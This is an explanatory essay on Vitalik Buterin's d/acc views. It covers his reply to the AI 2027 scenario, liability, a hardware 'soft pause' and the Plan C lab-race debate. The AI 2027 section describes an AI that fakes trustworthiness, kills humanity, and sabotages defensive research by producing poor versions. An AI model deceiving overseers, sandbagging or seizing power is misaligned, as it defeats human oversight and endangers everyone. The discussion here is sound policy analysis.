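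Buterin answered that flight is easy to specify and intelligence isn't. An engineer can design a wing without knowing anything about society, but much of people's success comes from skill at politics, which evolution has prepared human brains for. He added that developers already build the aeroplane around a bird, since they train AI on enormous amounts of human writing and video. That training explains why human knowledge is useful to AI, but it doesn't show that AI needs living people, just as a designer can learn from birds without putting one in the plane.

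Buterin came close to granting this. He asked what competition would do in the long run, even if humans were useful for now, and cited *The Age of Em*, the economist Robin Hanson's book about a society of uploaded minds. In Hanson's world, the minds that copy themselves the most come to dominate the population, until nobody has any leisure left. Buterin worried that competition might eventually favour less and less conscious minds. In such a world, he said, he might leave on a spacecraft at 99 per cent of the speed of light. This would only work for someone who stayed slightly ahead of the competition, and it would not help anyone else on Earth.

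His position also conflicted with an argument in his own essay. He had rejected the *Star Trek* future, in which ordinary humans command clever computers, partly because civilisations that gave humans a smaller role would outperform the others. Merging narrows the gap between person and machine, but the same argument applies if the biological part is still the slowest. Uploading might avoid this problem because an upload can run on faster hardware. One of the LessWrong readers who opposed merging favoured something similar, which was to keep AI simple, create digital humans and let them improve while keeping what makes them human. Uploading would still have to happen before somebody built a superintelligence from scratch.

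Wiblin also wondered whether losing control would be so bad. He had enjoyed being a child, when his parents ran everything and he understood little of what they were doing. Buterin replied that many people would rather live harshly as a lion than peacefully as a sheep, and pointed to founders who keep working after making tens of millions. Wiblin suspected that such people are over-represented in the news, but Buterin's goal doesn't depend on how many of them there are. People who enjoyed childhood also usually had kind parents, whom they did not choose.

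Merging with AI may still be worth some research as a long-term hope, and Buterin is probably right that building tools that help people think is safer than racing to build an independent superintelligence. But critics have refuted the case for merging as a protection against superintelligence. It needs time that d/acc can't guarantee, and somebody would have to restrain competition afterwards.

### Buterin and the AI 2027 scenario

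In July 2025, Buterin largely left merging aside and argued that defence itself could work. He was responding to *AI 2027*, a scenario published that April by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, with Scott Alexander and others. In its bad ending, the American company OpenBrain races a Chinese rival. OpenBrain's AI persuades everybody that it is trustworthy, and the two countries' AIs become a single system called Consensus-1. In mid-2030, Consensus-1 quietly spreads a dozen biological weapons through the world's cities, triggers them with a chemical spray, and uses drones to kill the survivors. *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, 2025) reposts Buterin's reply on LessWrong and answers it point by point.

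Buterin expected AI to take longer but did not dispute the scenario's dates. He argued that the scenario contradicted itself, because it forecast that by 2029 AI would have cured cancer and ageing and people could upload their minds, yet in 2030 everyone would be as easy to kill as in 2025. He thought that if the strongest AI could cover the world's fields with factories by 2030, the second-strongest could surely put sensors, lamps and filters in buildings.

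Buterin started with biology. R0 is the average number of people one infected person infects when nobody is immune, and an outbreak dies out if measures push that number below one. He estimated that cleaner air could cut transmission by a factor of 4, that telling people at once that they are infected could cut it by a factor of 3, and that modestly strengthening the immune system in the nose and lungs could cut it by a factor of 1.5. Multiplied together, these make 18. He put the combined effect at roughly 10 to 20, or more, and said it would stop every existing airborne disease, even measles.

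The arithmetic supports this only near the top of his range. Estimates of R0 for measles often run from 12 to 18. If R0 is 18, a twentyfold cut brings it to 0.9 and the outbreak fades, but a tenfold cut leaves it at 1.8, and new cases nearly double with each round of infection. In 2024 Buterin guessed that filtering would reduce an R0 of 18 to nine or perhaps lower, a smaller effect than the fourfold cut he assumed a year later. The estimates also assume that nearly everyone has the equipment and that infected people stay at home. Even so, slowing a plague gives people time to make a vaccine, and the calculation is a good argument for clean air whatever one thinks of AI.

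Consensus-1's weapons are supposed to spread without symptoms, so Buterin proposed looking for them directly. Common PCR tests detect only the genetic sequences they are designed to find, but newer methods can detect unfamiliar ones. Putting sensors that use these methods everywhere would make a silent pandemic hard to hide. He admitted that his biological defences did not cover mosquito-sized drones or "mirror life", organisms built from mirror images of the usual biological molecules, which the immune system might fail to recognise. He thought people could defend against these too, but did not explain how.

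Buterin wanted to make an attack likely enough to fail, at least partly, that an AI already in a powerful position would not try it. He did not expect humans to win cleanly. Kokotajlo conceded that events would probably be messier than the scenario, which he and his co-authors had kept simple partly for length. He also agreed that careful preparation could defeat any particular attack, including this one, if a trustworthy rival AI carried it out. But he thought the attacking AI would be both more skilled and in a stronger position. Deterrence has a further weakness that neither discussed. It works on an AI that has to act soon, but a patient one could wait while it gained control of the defences.

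On computer security, Buterin relied on an argument he had already made to Wiblin. He argued that an AI that finds software flaws helps attackers at first, because they can search programs already in use. Once everyone has it, developers run it on their code before release, which leaves attackers nothing to find. He expected flaws to remain in unimportant software, because companies would rather add features than make it perfect, and wherever people had trouble saying what they wanted a program to do. He thought neither exception mattered much for the systems that keep people alive.

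His evidence was a graph, compiled by an AI research tool, that showed bugs per thousand lines of code falling. This is weak support, because a program with fewer bugs per line but many more lines can be just as easy to break into. The argument about who searches for bugs first is stronger. Searching first gives defenders an advantage they lack in biology, because they can fix a program in an afternoon. Wiblin's contrast between patching machines and patching people holds up here. But defenders have to get the bug-finding tool early and install the repairs, and people often leave old equipment running for years. Of the defences Buterin proposes, secure software is probably the one AI could improve most.

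Kokotajlo thought even perfect security would not be enough. If France's power grid resisted every hacker, Consensus-1 might fail to win in one strike, but France would still face an army of robots made in American and Chinese factories. Lukas Finnveden, another AI safety researcher, pointed out that Buterin had tried to address this by calling for local control of police and physical security. Finnveden doubted that police AIs could resist a national military's AIs. The military could buy AIs from several companies, but those AIs might all turn out hostile and split the gains.

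Tom Davidson, who studies how AI might take power, was more hopeful. He suggested that any of the AIs might prefer to tell humans about the plot in return for a reward, and that humans could use courts and laws to make their promises credible. Finnveden supported making such offers, but thought there was less than an even chance that humanity would offer enough. If humans have to bargain, their filters and secure networks might give them some bargaining power by making a takeover harder.

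### Who builds the defences?

Buterin's reply was weakest on persuasion. He wanted people to have their own AI, running on their own device and acting in their interest, to help them resist a brilliant manipulator even if it was slightly less capable itself. An early version was Message Checker, a Taiwanese app that looks for scams and rumours in people's messages without sending the messages elsewhere. He admitted that universal adoption would be hard to achieve within a few years, and suggested that it might be enough to protect the politicians, officials and programmers who make the important decisions.

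Kokotajlo asked where the adviser would come from. In his scenario, OpenBrain has no honest rival with an AI nearly as good as its own. The Chinese company's AI is also hostile, and American leaders would not trust it anyway. Some people had developed delusions while talking to chatbots, and Yudkowsky, who had not yet read Buterin's reply, asked those who expect protective AI to stay ahead of harmful AI why nobody had already built an AI to talk these people out of their delusions. This is a fair test of Dai's asymmetry, because companies had earned money from engaging chatbots and few had a reason to build the remedy in advance.

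The same objection applies to every defence. Abram Demski, an AI alignment researcher, observed that in the scenario all the best AIs are on the same side. If a vaccine or a detector threatened their plans, they could fail to invent it or produce a poor version. Davidson thought people might notice. A company could ask its AI for the fifty most promising defensive projects and human experts for their own fifty. If the experts listed an excellent idea that the AI had left out, the company would have evidence of sabotage and could train the AI to stop.

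Kokotajlo doubted that anybody would act on such evidence. He compared the AI to OpenAI, where outside experts could easily list ten reforms to prevent a dangerous concentration of power. If the company adopted none of them, he thought, nobody would treat that as proof of bad intentions. He expected a hostile AI to fund many impressive defensive projects and neglect the few that would stop it. Finnveden replied that the comparison depends on how many people are suspicious. A few nonprofits can't make OpenAI change, but the government and most of civil society together probably could. Kokotajlo accepted this, and said he had imagined leaders who trusted the AI and only a few worried employees below them.

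This objection is the most damaging to Buterin's argument, but it affects some defences much more than others. Anyone can test an air filter with a particle counter, whoever designed it. A small program can check a mathematical proof that software lacks a certain kind of flaw, even if a hostile AI wrote the proof. There is no comparable test for an adviser that judges political arguments. Thane Ruthenis, another LessWrong commenter, thought that even checkable tools from a superintelligence would contain traps, because it could exploit errors in the proof checker or in people's understanding of what it had proved. That is a good reason to use a checker that people built and tested before the superintelligence existed. The risk of misunderstanding a proof also relates to Buterin's own warning that the hard part of security is saying exactly what one wants.

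Defences are therefore most useful if people install them before they have to trust a superintelligence to supply them. This favours filters and secure infrastructure over the wearable device Buterin imagined, which would print and inject medicines as new germs appeared. It also makes Moulange's complaint that defenders lack special access to new models more urgent.

Kokotajlo shared Buterin's worry about relying on a single dominant AI, and agreed that hostility to open source becomes riskier if defence can work. He rejected only Buterin's preference for protecting potential victims over hunting down attackers. He pointed out that society deals with murder mostly by catching murderers, because it can't put everybody in body armour. He thought superintelligence called for the same approach, and that the most powerful AI at any moment had to be trustworthy, even if weaker ones were not.

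He then challenged Buterin to write his own version of the scenario in a few pages, starting with defences that people could begin building now and ending around 2035. He predicted that Buterin would get stuck when he had to say who would build the protective tools and when. Both men agreed that it would help if superintelligence arrived later. Buterin wrote that it would be less risky in ten years than in three, and less risky still in thirty.

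## Does d/acc ask for AI to be slowed or regulated?

Buterin and Kokotajlo agreed in 2025 that superintelligence would be less dangerous if it arrived later. It is much less clear whether d/acc calls for delaying it, because Buterin's 2023 essay left open who should discourage dangerous technologies, and how.

Buterin came closest to the subject in *My techno-optimism*, where he reported nine small online polls. He asked people whether they would rather let a particular group monopolise highly advanced AI or delay it by ten years for everyone. The groups included companies, governments and a multinational body. Delay won all nine polls, seven of them by at least two to one.

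The polls are decent evidence that people who follow Buterin online distrust monopolies, but poor evidence that the public wants a pause. He offered only two answers, so nobody could vote for many developers building AI at once, which is roughly what was happening. The delay in the question also needed no enforcement, whereas a real one would need somebody with power over every AI laboratory in the world, and the respondents had declined to trust any single group with that much power.

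Mowshowitz objects that a ten-year delay only postpones the problem, which is right if people use those years as they would have anyway. Buterin largely agrees. He told 80,000 Hours in 2024 that any delay is temporary, since eventually even a laptop will be able to run a superintelligence, and that people need to know what they will use the time for. He meant his list of defences as part of the answer.

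One LessWrong reader complained that the d/acc label left out people who want some technologies slowed or stopped. Another later clarified that d/acc had been worth attempting as a shared label, not that it had succeeded. Nielsen described Buterin's stance as not solely "stop", "slow down" or "go faster", which is accurate but not specific enough for a legislator who has to vote on a bill.

### Anarchy or totalitarianism

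80,000 Hours advertised its interview with Buterin partly as a discussion of whether people's views on AI regulation depend less on AI than on whether they fear anarchy or totalitarianism more. Wiblin, the interviewer, suggested this idea to Buterin, who answered "absolutely".

Buterin then argued that distrust of authority is not limited to American libertarians, since many countries ban American technology partly out of fear of American spying. People might accept their own government taking control of the world for the sake of safety, he said, but they would feel differently if a randomly chosen major government turned out to be Russia's or China's. In *Fear of centralized power vs. fear of misaligned AGI*, a LessWrong reader who had found the interview more interesting than the essay admitted they had missed how much opposition to AI regulation comes from fear of centralised power.

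One of Buterin's objections to a pause was that enforcing it would take something close to a global government. A company that stopped just short of building a superintelligence that kills everyone would have a product worth trillions of dollars, and the enforcer would have to be strong enough to make companies and countries give that up. He expected that people with other aims would then try to seize this government. They might start by banning the use of genetic engineering to raise human intelligence, a use he favours, and end by halting economic growth.

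Wiblin replied that nearly everyone in the dispute would at least regard a general halt to technology as an undesirable side effect. But Buterin was worried about who would control the enforcers later, and their founders' good intentions wouldn't settle that. Buterin's own example of nuclear weapons is a better reply, because governments built intrusive inspections for them and the inspections stayed limited to nuclear weapons. He thought this worked because a clear line separates nuclear weapons from other things, and he thought nobody had found such a line for AI.

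He did suggest one partial substitute, exempting any AI that runs on ordinary consumer hardware. People value open models because they can run them privately, adapt them and rely on them not to disappear. Hardly anyone can do this with a model too big for a home computer, so users would lose little of what they value if only the biggest models were regulated. He said British officials he had met that week liked regulating by scale, but expected companies building the biggest models to resist.

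Wiblin remarked that a 1 to 10 per cent chance of disaster is almost the most inconvenient figure to believe in, because at one in a thousand he would speed up and at one in two he would demand a drastic change of course. Buterin agreed and compared the problem to Covid. He said everyone would have agreed to close everything down early in 2020 if the disease had killed 45 per cent of the people it infected, and nobody would have cared if it had been no worse than flu.

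In 2024 Buterin leaned towards preparing to regulate. Britain was building up its ability to test AI models before imposing many rules on them, and he thought this avoided the problem with acting too early, which is that people ignore the next alarm after a false one. He was "totally open" to learning over the following decade that specific sectors had to slow down. He also admitted that nobody knew whether there would be a clear warning in time to act.

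Without rules, both sides could abuse the label. Wiblin imagined an accelerationist complaining that opponents of any project could use d/acc to insist that its builders work on something else. Buterin thought that was fair, and added that a safety hawk could complain that accelerationists would call whatever they were building defensive. He had seen similar relabelling in Ethereum, where people responded to his posts with a 10 per cent change in behaviour and a 90 per cent change in how they described it.

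### Who should pay for the damage

Buterin returned to the question on 5 January 2025 in *d/acc: one year later*. He wrote that the most compelling argument against his first essay came from people working on AI safety. They said his defences would be fine if strong AI were 50 years away, but it might be three years away, with superintelligence three years after that. In that case people would also have to "slow down the bad" through regulations that might upset powerful people. He conceded that the first essay had made only vague appeals not to build risky forms of superintelligence, and asked what he would support if the risk was high and the deadline perhaps five years off.

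Buterin began with two reasons to be cautious about regulation. California's SB-1047 bill would have required safety tests for models that cost over $100 million to train, and would have made careless developers liable for harm. Buterin had disagreed with critics who called it a threat to open source, because it applied only to the most expensive models. But he came to think it was too specific to 2024, because the Chinese company DeepSeek had since trained a strong model for about $6 million, and developers were shifting their spending from training models to running them. His second reason was that he thought armies were the most likely cause of a catastrophe, and governments normally exempt their armies from safety rules.

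Buterin therefore preferred to start with liability, which means letting people sue whoever caused the harm. A court doesn't need to know in advance what kind of model will be dangerous, so the rule is less likely to go out of date. He considered four groups who might have to pay.

| Who would be liable | Buterin's reason | The difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Users of the AI | They decide what it does, so they would want tools that stay under their control | Some are poor or anonymous |
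| Deployers, who offer it as a service | They have money and influence over safety | Open models may have no deployer to sue |
| Developers, who build it | They have money and influence over safety | Others can alter an open model after its release |
| Owners of equipment that an AI hijacks to cause a catastrophe | They would have to secure their computers and laboratories in advance | They may be victims themselves |

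Buterin raised three of the difficulties in the last column, all but the one about hijacked equipment. He thought users who couldn't pay mattered less than people suppose, because the average customer of an AI company can pay and would want products that don't expose them to lawsuits. He wasn't very worried about open models either, because he expected the most powerful ones to be closed.

Making equipment owners liable is the most original of these ideas and fits d/acc best. It needn't slow AI down, and it would give hospitals, power companies and laboratories a reason to buy defences they now neglect. This partly answers Nielsen's complaint that Buterin had never said how markets should change. But a small clinic can't secure its computers as well as a large cloud company can, and might hand them over to one for protection. Liability would then concentrate power. Buterin did warn against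 imposing it everywhere, because small innovators need to work without fear of lawsuits.

Liability is weakest against the disasters that Buterin fears most. Suppose a company worth $100 billion takes a 1 per cent chance of causing $10 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $100 billion, but a court can't take more than the company has, so its expected liability is at most $1 billion, a hundredth of the expected damage. Nobody could sue after an extinction, and Buterin acknowledged that lawsuits couldn't reach armies.

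### The soft pause

Buterin wrote that he would go beyond liability only if he became convinced that it was not "muscular" enough. He would then favour a "soft pause", the ability to cut the world's available computing power by about 90 to 99 per cent for one or two years at a critical moment. He thought a year of treating the danger like a war could be worth a hundred years of complacent work. The pause would begin when AI close to superintelligence started doing things that risked catastrophe. Until then, he argued, having the ability to pause would do developers little harm.

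Buterin mentioned simple methods, such as making owners register their hardware and prove where it is, and a more elaborate one. Manufacturers would put a secure chip in industrial AI hardware, which would keep running only if it received three digital signatures every week, one from each of three major international bodies. At least one of these bodies would have no military ties. Every machine would accept the same signatures, so nobody could switch on one country's machines and leave another's off, and an army couldn't easily get an exemption.

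This design answers several of Buterin's objections to a pause. It exempts laptops, and the nuisance of going online every week for a signature should discourage people from extending it to them. It is also hard to use against a particular enemy, and Buterin wanted any limits to apply equally to everyone. He contrasted the design with American export controls and with a proposal by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, that the United States should race to a decisive lead and then force China to accept limits.

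But because all three signatures are required, any one body can stop the world's industrial AI by withholding its own. That makes a pause easy to start, as someone afraid of superintelligence would want. It also lets each body threaten a shutdown to get something unrelated. Buterin had warned Wiblin that people would fight over any such mechanism, and making the shutdown all-or-nothing prevents only some kinds of abuse.

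A cut in computing power also loses its effect as methods improve. If developers can get the same result with a third of the computing power each year, a tenfold cut sets them back by about two years' worth of improvements, and a hundredfold cut by about four. Better methods could therefore cancel a tenfold cut by the end of a two-year pause, though researchers with fewer machines would probably find improvements more slowly. Buterin called liability and the soft pause "temporary stopgaps", since a laptop will probably be able to do in five years whatever a supercomputer can do now, and he wanted people to use the time to build d/acc's defences.

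### How people reacted to the soft pause

The crypto press tended to leave out the conditions. Coinspeaker's *Ethereum Co-founder Vitalik Buterin Cites Dangers of AI, Shares Solution* (2025), published the day after the essay, opened by reporting that Buterin had suggested a 99 per cent reduction in computing power for one to two years. It also reported that he had said superintelligence was just five years away, when he had written that it might take five years or fifty. Jaupi's headline, *Vitalik Calls for "Soft Pause" on AI Development to Mitigate Risks*, likewise presented a fallback as a demand.

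Windows Central quoted Buterin's request for the "capability" to cut computing power, so its readers could see that he wasn't asking for an immediate cut. But it discussed him alongside Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who puts the chance that AI ends humanity at 99.999999 per cent and thinks the only safe course is not to build it. Buterin put the chance below 10 per cent and wanted the ability to cut computing power only as an option that people might never have to use.

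Coinlive carried an exchange between Buterin and a user who strongly opposed d/acc and called the soft pause naive because nobody would enforce it with military power. This objection could have come from an accelerationist or from someone who wanted a much stricter pause. Buterin agreed that the task was daunting, but thought it less difficult than other kinds of pause. He argued that countries would make the important decisions before the dangerous period began, and that a country that wanted to cheat would have to spend months manufacturing new hardware instead of secretly flipping a few switches.

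Buterin's answer deals with countries that join and then cheat, but the hardware can't make a country join. He admitted that somebody would have to do the hard work of getting governments to cooperate. Even for cheats, needing a few months to prepare is a modest obstacle if the pause lasts one or two years. Most of the world's AI machines would also need the secure chips before the pause, and machines sold before the chips were introduced wouldn't have them. If superintelligence is five years away, manufacturers would have to start installing the chips almost at once.

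The leading accelerationists seem not to have replied directly when the essay appeared. Verdon's later argument that a government would have to watch every person in a basement does not apply to this proposal, because Buterin targeted only industrial hardware and accepted leaving 1 to 10 per cent of the world's computing power running. Verdon's other argument, that less scrupulous developers would get ahead, is harder to dismiss, for the same reason that the unnamed critic's was.

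Buterin accepted the argument about short deadlines made by people who wanted an immediate pause, but he made the pause depend on warning signs. In Kokotajlo's scenario the AI seems trustworthy until the day it attacks, so the signs that would justify a pause might never appear. Slowing down before anyone had proof would be safer in that case. If an AI misbehaved openly first, Buterin's plan would get most of the benefit of an immediate pause while giving up much less.

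### From data centres to November 2026

In December 2025, Buterin applied these views to a real proposal, Senator Bernie Sanders's call for a national halt to building data centres. Davidson (2025) reported in *Bernie Sanders endorses data center moratorium* that Sanders was probably the first member of Congress to call for one. Sanders cited AI's effects on jobs and on children's development. Buterin responded on 17 December with a list of arguments for and against, which energy001, a site that reposts crypto news, reproduced in part. The first argument in favour was "slowdown gud". Against the halt, he wrote that it would be more useful to build a pause button for a more critical moment.

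Asianet Newsable's *Vitalik Buterin Pushes Back On Bernie Sanders’ Call To Pause AI Data* (2025) ran the list under a headline in which Buterin says that slowing AI now "misses the real risk". He did prefer the pause button, but he hadn't rejected slowing down, since he put it among the advantages. A country could also adopt both measures, because they do different things. A moratorium stops a country adding data centres but leaves existing machines running, while the pause button would let building continue and then switch nearly everything off.

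Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez turned the call into a bill on 25 March 2026, the day a16z crypto released Buterin's debate with Verdon. In *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, Sanders's office described the aim as a pause to "ensure the safety of humanity". That is much closer to Buterin's concerns than Sanders's original reasons were.

By late 2026 Buterin had less reason to think there was plenty of time. Slow progress had reassured him in 2024, and he had even wondered whether engineers at the AI companies were holding back out of concern for safety, though he wasn't convinced. On 28 November, in *Contra Scott on SURA*, Buterin (2026) observed that AI had gone from chatbots to proving the Riemann hypothesis in two years. He wrote that anyone who expected world-destroying AI within three years would naturally be appalled that the people building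 it believed this too and were "STILL GOING FULL SPEED AHEAD".

Buterin was arguing against Scott Alexander, who wants careful companies to stay ahead of reckless ones, and said he had only medium confidence in his own view. He still looked for safeguards that don't depend on trusting one company. EconoTimes' *Vitalik Buterin Calls for AI Safeguards Beyond One Company* (2026) listed these as open access to models, distributed defences, cryptographic checks and international oversight.

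## Should one careful lab lead, or should powerful AI be spread widely?

Verdon and Buterin agreed easily on open models, but people worried about AI are divided over them. Those who mainly fear tyranny want powerful AI in many hands, so that nobody can use it to dominate the rest. Those who mainly fear losing control of AI see each new developer as another group that might make the fatal mistake, and think competition leaves all of them less time to be careful. In November 2026 Buterin fell out over this question with Scott Alexander, one of his heroes since he was a teenager.

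### Economies of scale

In *My techno-optimism*, Buterin trusted no single institution to build superintelligence, but he also doubted that a balance among many builders would last. Mowshowitz went further and thought nobody had yet described a balance among many powerful AIs that would last and be acceptable to humans.

Dai gave a reason to expect concentration even if no AI suddenly pulls ahead. In a comment on the essay, he linked to his earlier post on economies of scale. Many industries favour large companies, which spread their fixed costs over more sales. But companies eventually stop growing, partly because the people in them want different things, so managers have to monitor, bargain and guard against being misled. Dai argued that copies of one AI, all loyal to the same owner, would avoid most of these coordination costs, and that their owner could profitably take over much larger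 parts of the economy.

For example, suppose each division of a company earns 100, and coordinating each pair of divisions costs 2. Ten divisions make 45 pairs and a hundred make 4,950, so costs grow much faster than earnings, and profit peaks at about 50 divisions. If AI cuts the cost per pair to 0.2, profit peaks at about 500 divisions. If the cost falls to zero, every added division increases profit.

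Dai's argument leaves out competition law, and the possibility that copies of one AI would share blind spots and miss ideas that a variety of firms would find. But it doesn't require the AI to be hostile, and air filters and secure software would not help against the problem it describes. Buterin later took up a similar worry in his essay *Balance of Power*. According to Cryptonewz's *Vitalik Calls for Decentralized Future to Prevent Societal Collapse*, he argued that economies of scale now outpace the forces that used to counterbalance them. He proposed making companies share technology and protecting "adversarial interoperability", which means building products that work with a dominant company's products without its permission.

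Dai is less hopeful that any such remedy exists. In *Wei Dai's Shortform*, he writes that the economics of advanced AI may favour concentrated power whatever people do. This is one of several problems that make him think the world probably needs to pause AI for a long time, perhaps decades.

### SURA and Plan C

In the autumn of 2026 Alexander published *Against SURA*. SURA, short for "Stop Unilaterally, Raise Awareness", is his name for a set of views he opposes. *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes his definition. By that definition, people who hold these views think an AI company that takes the danger seriously must stop even if its competitors carry on. They think its worried employees should resign, even if they work on safety and think their company is better than the others. They also think a worried country should ban or heavily restrict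 AI alone, even if China does not. Alexander adds that they have no plan for what happens if the race continues anyway.

When Buterin describes SURA, he mentions only the employees, who should leave and then explain their concerns to the media and governments. So the two men are partly arguing about different things, because a person can want a researcher to resign without wanting the United States to stop alone.

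Alexander would prefer what he calls Plan A, a pause that everyone, including governments, agrees to. He thinks this probably won't happen, so he wants to protect a fallback, Plan C. In Buterin's summary, companies that care about *alignment* (making an AI's goals match human values) race to widen their lead over companies that don't. When AI is about to become dangerously superintelligent, the careful companies pause together, use their lead to make one AI as safe as possible, and release it just before the others catch up.

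According to Mowshowitz's summary, Alexander objects that SURA ruins Plan C for the sake of Plan A while also making Plan A less likely. A pause needs public alarm, informed politicians and technology for checking that nobody cheats. Plan C needs companies whose staff care about alignment, and SURA says those people should leave.

Supporters of SURA think that resignations raise awareness and so make a pause more likely. If they are right, whether this is worth the damage to Plan C depends heavily on how good the fallback is. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that the world agrees to a pause, and a 90 per cent chance that humanity survives if it does. Suppose a wave of resignations would raise the chance of agreement to 15 per cent but reduce the chance of surviving under Plan C by a tenth.

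| Chance of surviving under Plan C | Overall chance without resignations | Overall chance with resignations |
|---|---|---|
| 50 per cent | 54 per cent | 52 per cent |
| 10 per cent | 18 per cent | 21 per cent |

Under these invented figures, someone who thinks a careful lab has a 50% chance of aligning a superintelligence should want its researchers to stay, while someone who thinks it would almost certainly fail should want them to leave. Much of the seemingly moral disagreement is therefore about how hard alignment is and what resignations achieve.

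Mowshowitz concedes that a large share of humanity's chances may lie in Plan C, and calls this Alexander's strongest point. But he doubts that resignations harm Plan C. He expects reasonable forms of SURA to help it slightly, though he isn't sure. If he is right, they are the better choice in both rows of the table. He also thinks that people building something that might kill everyone need a very good reason not to stop.

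An Anthropic researcher's resignation that autumn gives some support to both Mowshowitz and Alexander. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, reported that important staff still at Anthropic publicly endorsed the view that AI companies may be racing towards catastrophe. Earlier resignations had not had this effect. Mowshowitz can point out that a resignation led insiders to speak up, and Alexander that they did so without leaving.

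*Three Points About AI Safety* (Decker, 2026) makes an economic case for Alexander's side. Decker argues that safety takes money and time, because a company has to monitor its models and delay when something looks risky, and that only a company with a lead and some market power can do this. He argues that if the leaders paused, the companies behind them would catch up and everyone would take more risks. His post carried an advertisement for Mechanize, an AI startup, though he says his views are independent of his sponsor. He also sees no realistic way for AI to kill everyone within the next three years, and a reader who expects superintelligence sooner has less reason to share his calm about the race.

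### Buterin's case against a careful leader

Buterin argues against Plan C using Alexander's own earlier writing. *Guided by the Beauty of Our Weapons* distinguishes weapons that work equally well for good and bad people, such as violence and rhetoric, from logical debate, which works better for people who are right. Alexander advised readers to rely on debate, because otherwise they could win only by luck. Buterin thinks Plan C abandons this advice, because racing helps whoever does it and most people in a conflict believe they are the good side. He wants people to act in ways that would improve the world if everyone did the same.

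Plan C can shrink the careful lab's lead if its rival adopts the plan too. Suppose a careful lab would reach dangerous AI in 36 months and its nearest rival in 42. If the careful lab works 20 per cent faster, it arrives in 30 months and its lead doubles from six months to 12. But if the rival also believes that it is the careful one and speeds up by the same amount, it arrives in 35. The lead is then five months, and everyone has lost at least half a year in which they might have agreed on a pause or built defences. Alexander's plan does better if the rival is already going as fast as it can, because the careful lab's extra speed then widens its lead.

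Buterin compares Alexander's Plan C with a tweet by Suhail, an American technology entrepreneur, that he calls openly domineering and jingoistic. He finds Plan C much wiser in tone but functionally almost the same, because in both the good side must build powerful AI before the bad side does. This is unfair to Alexander's intentions, since a nationalist would use the lead to dominate others, while Alexander would use it to make AI safe. But outsiders can't tell in advance whether a lab will pause, so rivals and foreign governments have little reason to trust even a lab that will.

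EconoTimes' *Buterin Says Closed AI Race Could Put Global Power in Few Hands* (2026) reports Buterin's view that a plan for one lab to lead works only if that lab can align a powerful system, separate the system's capabilities from what makes it safe, and stay in control under the pressure of a race. If several labs follow the plan, each may treat a rival's speed or weaker safeguards as a threat. Labs would then have reason to keep secrets and trust fewer and fewer others to stay ahead.

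He sees this as part of a wider change among Bay Area intellectuals who discuss AI, from "large-coalition" thinking (looking for rules that everyone could live under) to "small-coalition" thinking (asking which small group should win). The charge fits Plan C well, but not Plan A, which would include every government and which Alexander prefers.

Buterin's remaining objection concerns people outside the leading country. He recalls that in the nineteenth century people outside Europe faced industrialised opponents without being industrialised themselves. Even if AI were only another industrial revolution, he thinks it natural to want everyone to share in it, instead of letting a few people in one country decide who will be a second-class citizen. EconoTimes reports that he also complains that AI labs' plans for sharing wealth focus on their own countries and give people abroad no enforceable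 claim. This objection holds even if alignment succeeds, because a perfectly obedient AI would serve whoever gave it orders, and it would be hard to make its owner keep a promise to be generous later.

### Alexander's reply

Alexander answered that he had repeatedly put bargaining first. *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026) quotes part of the reply. Alexander wants governments and companies to agree on a pause or, failing that, the most careful companies to pause among themselves. He accepts that the companies might fail to do so, but denies that people who have tried to bargain and failed should then press the better side to surrender.

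He offers several comparisons. He thinks both American parties lie constantly, but he supports the Democrats as the lesser evil and wouldn't ask their candidates to drop out if that would help the Republicans. He thinks war is evil, but he wouldn't ask Ukrainians to desert. He would like a world without nuclear weapons, but doesn't think a country should give up its own while its enemies keep theirs.

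Ben Pace, who objects strongly to Alexander's position, proposes other scenarios. In one, drug cartels are arming to overthrow the Mexican government, and a group of citizens arms itself to do so first, promising to restore democracy afterwards. Pace asks whether a government that had stopped the cartels should reward the citizens or arrest them too. In another, a company works on AI safety until it decides to build a doomsday device, on the grounds that its staff are more upstanding than its competitor's.

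The two sets of comparisons differ on whether it is safe for the better side to win. A Democratic president doesn't bring about the harm that Alexander fears from a Republican one, and Ukraine's survival doesn't destroy Russia. In Pace's comparisons, the citizens and the employee's company threaten the disaster they say they want to prevent. His comparisons fit better if even a careful lab would probably lose control of a superintelligence, and Alexander's fit better if the lab's care would make a large difference.

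Pace's Mexican example also assumes a government that has already stopped the cartels. No authority can currently stop every AI lab, and Alexander worries about what happens when people stop only the careful ones. His nuclear comparison has a different weakness. A country can keep its weapons in storage to deter an enemy, but under Plan C the careful lab has to build its superintelligence and eventually release it.

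### Can one lab pause for a while?

A lab has options besides racing and giving up. In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, Irving (2026) argues that Alexander attacked the weakest version of a pause by one lab and admitted it deep in his post. In Irving's version, a company stops training more capable models and moves the staff doing that work to alignment and products. It defines the pause to suit its own organisation and resumes training if others don't follow.

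Alexander had thought it easier to persuade companies to promise to pause if others joined. Irving disagrees, because a company that made this promise would have to judge from ambiguous signs what its competitors were doing, and companies seldom act on that kind of evidence. Irving's version has less of this problem, but the company still has to decide when to give up waiting. The company would also lose some of its lead, though much less than under an open-ended stop.

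Mowshowitz (2026) reported in *AI #197* that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had published an essay called *We Must Pace the Frontier: Part 2*. In it, Amodei set out what he thinks AI legislation should include and described steps Anthropic had already taken unilaterally. Unlike those steps, legislation could also bind Anthropic's American rivals.

### Open weights

Open models are the most disputed of the safeguards Buterin wants in place of a single leader. According to EconoTimes, he argues that published weights reduce the advantage of closed labs and give more people access to defensive tools. He sympathises with the Chinese and other labs that publish their models' weights, because countries without a leading lab would otherwise depend on a few foreign companies. American critics accuse some of these labs of training on the outputs of American models and call them "distillation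 attackers", an insult Buterin finds hard to take seriously.

Open models weaken a monopoly, but they don't answer all of Dai's argument. Anyone with the weights can run a copy, but someone with a million chips can run far more copies than someone with one. Open models also have to stay near the frontier. If AI improves faster and faster, as Buterin fears, a closed lab could pull far ahead of models that are only a few months older.

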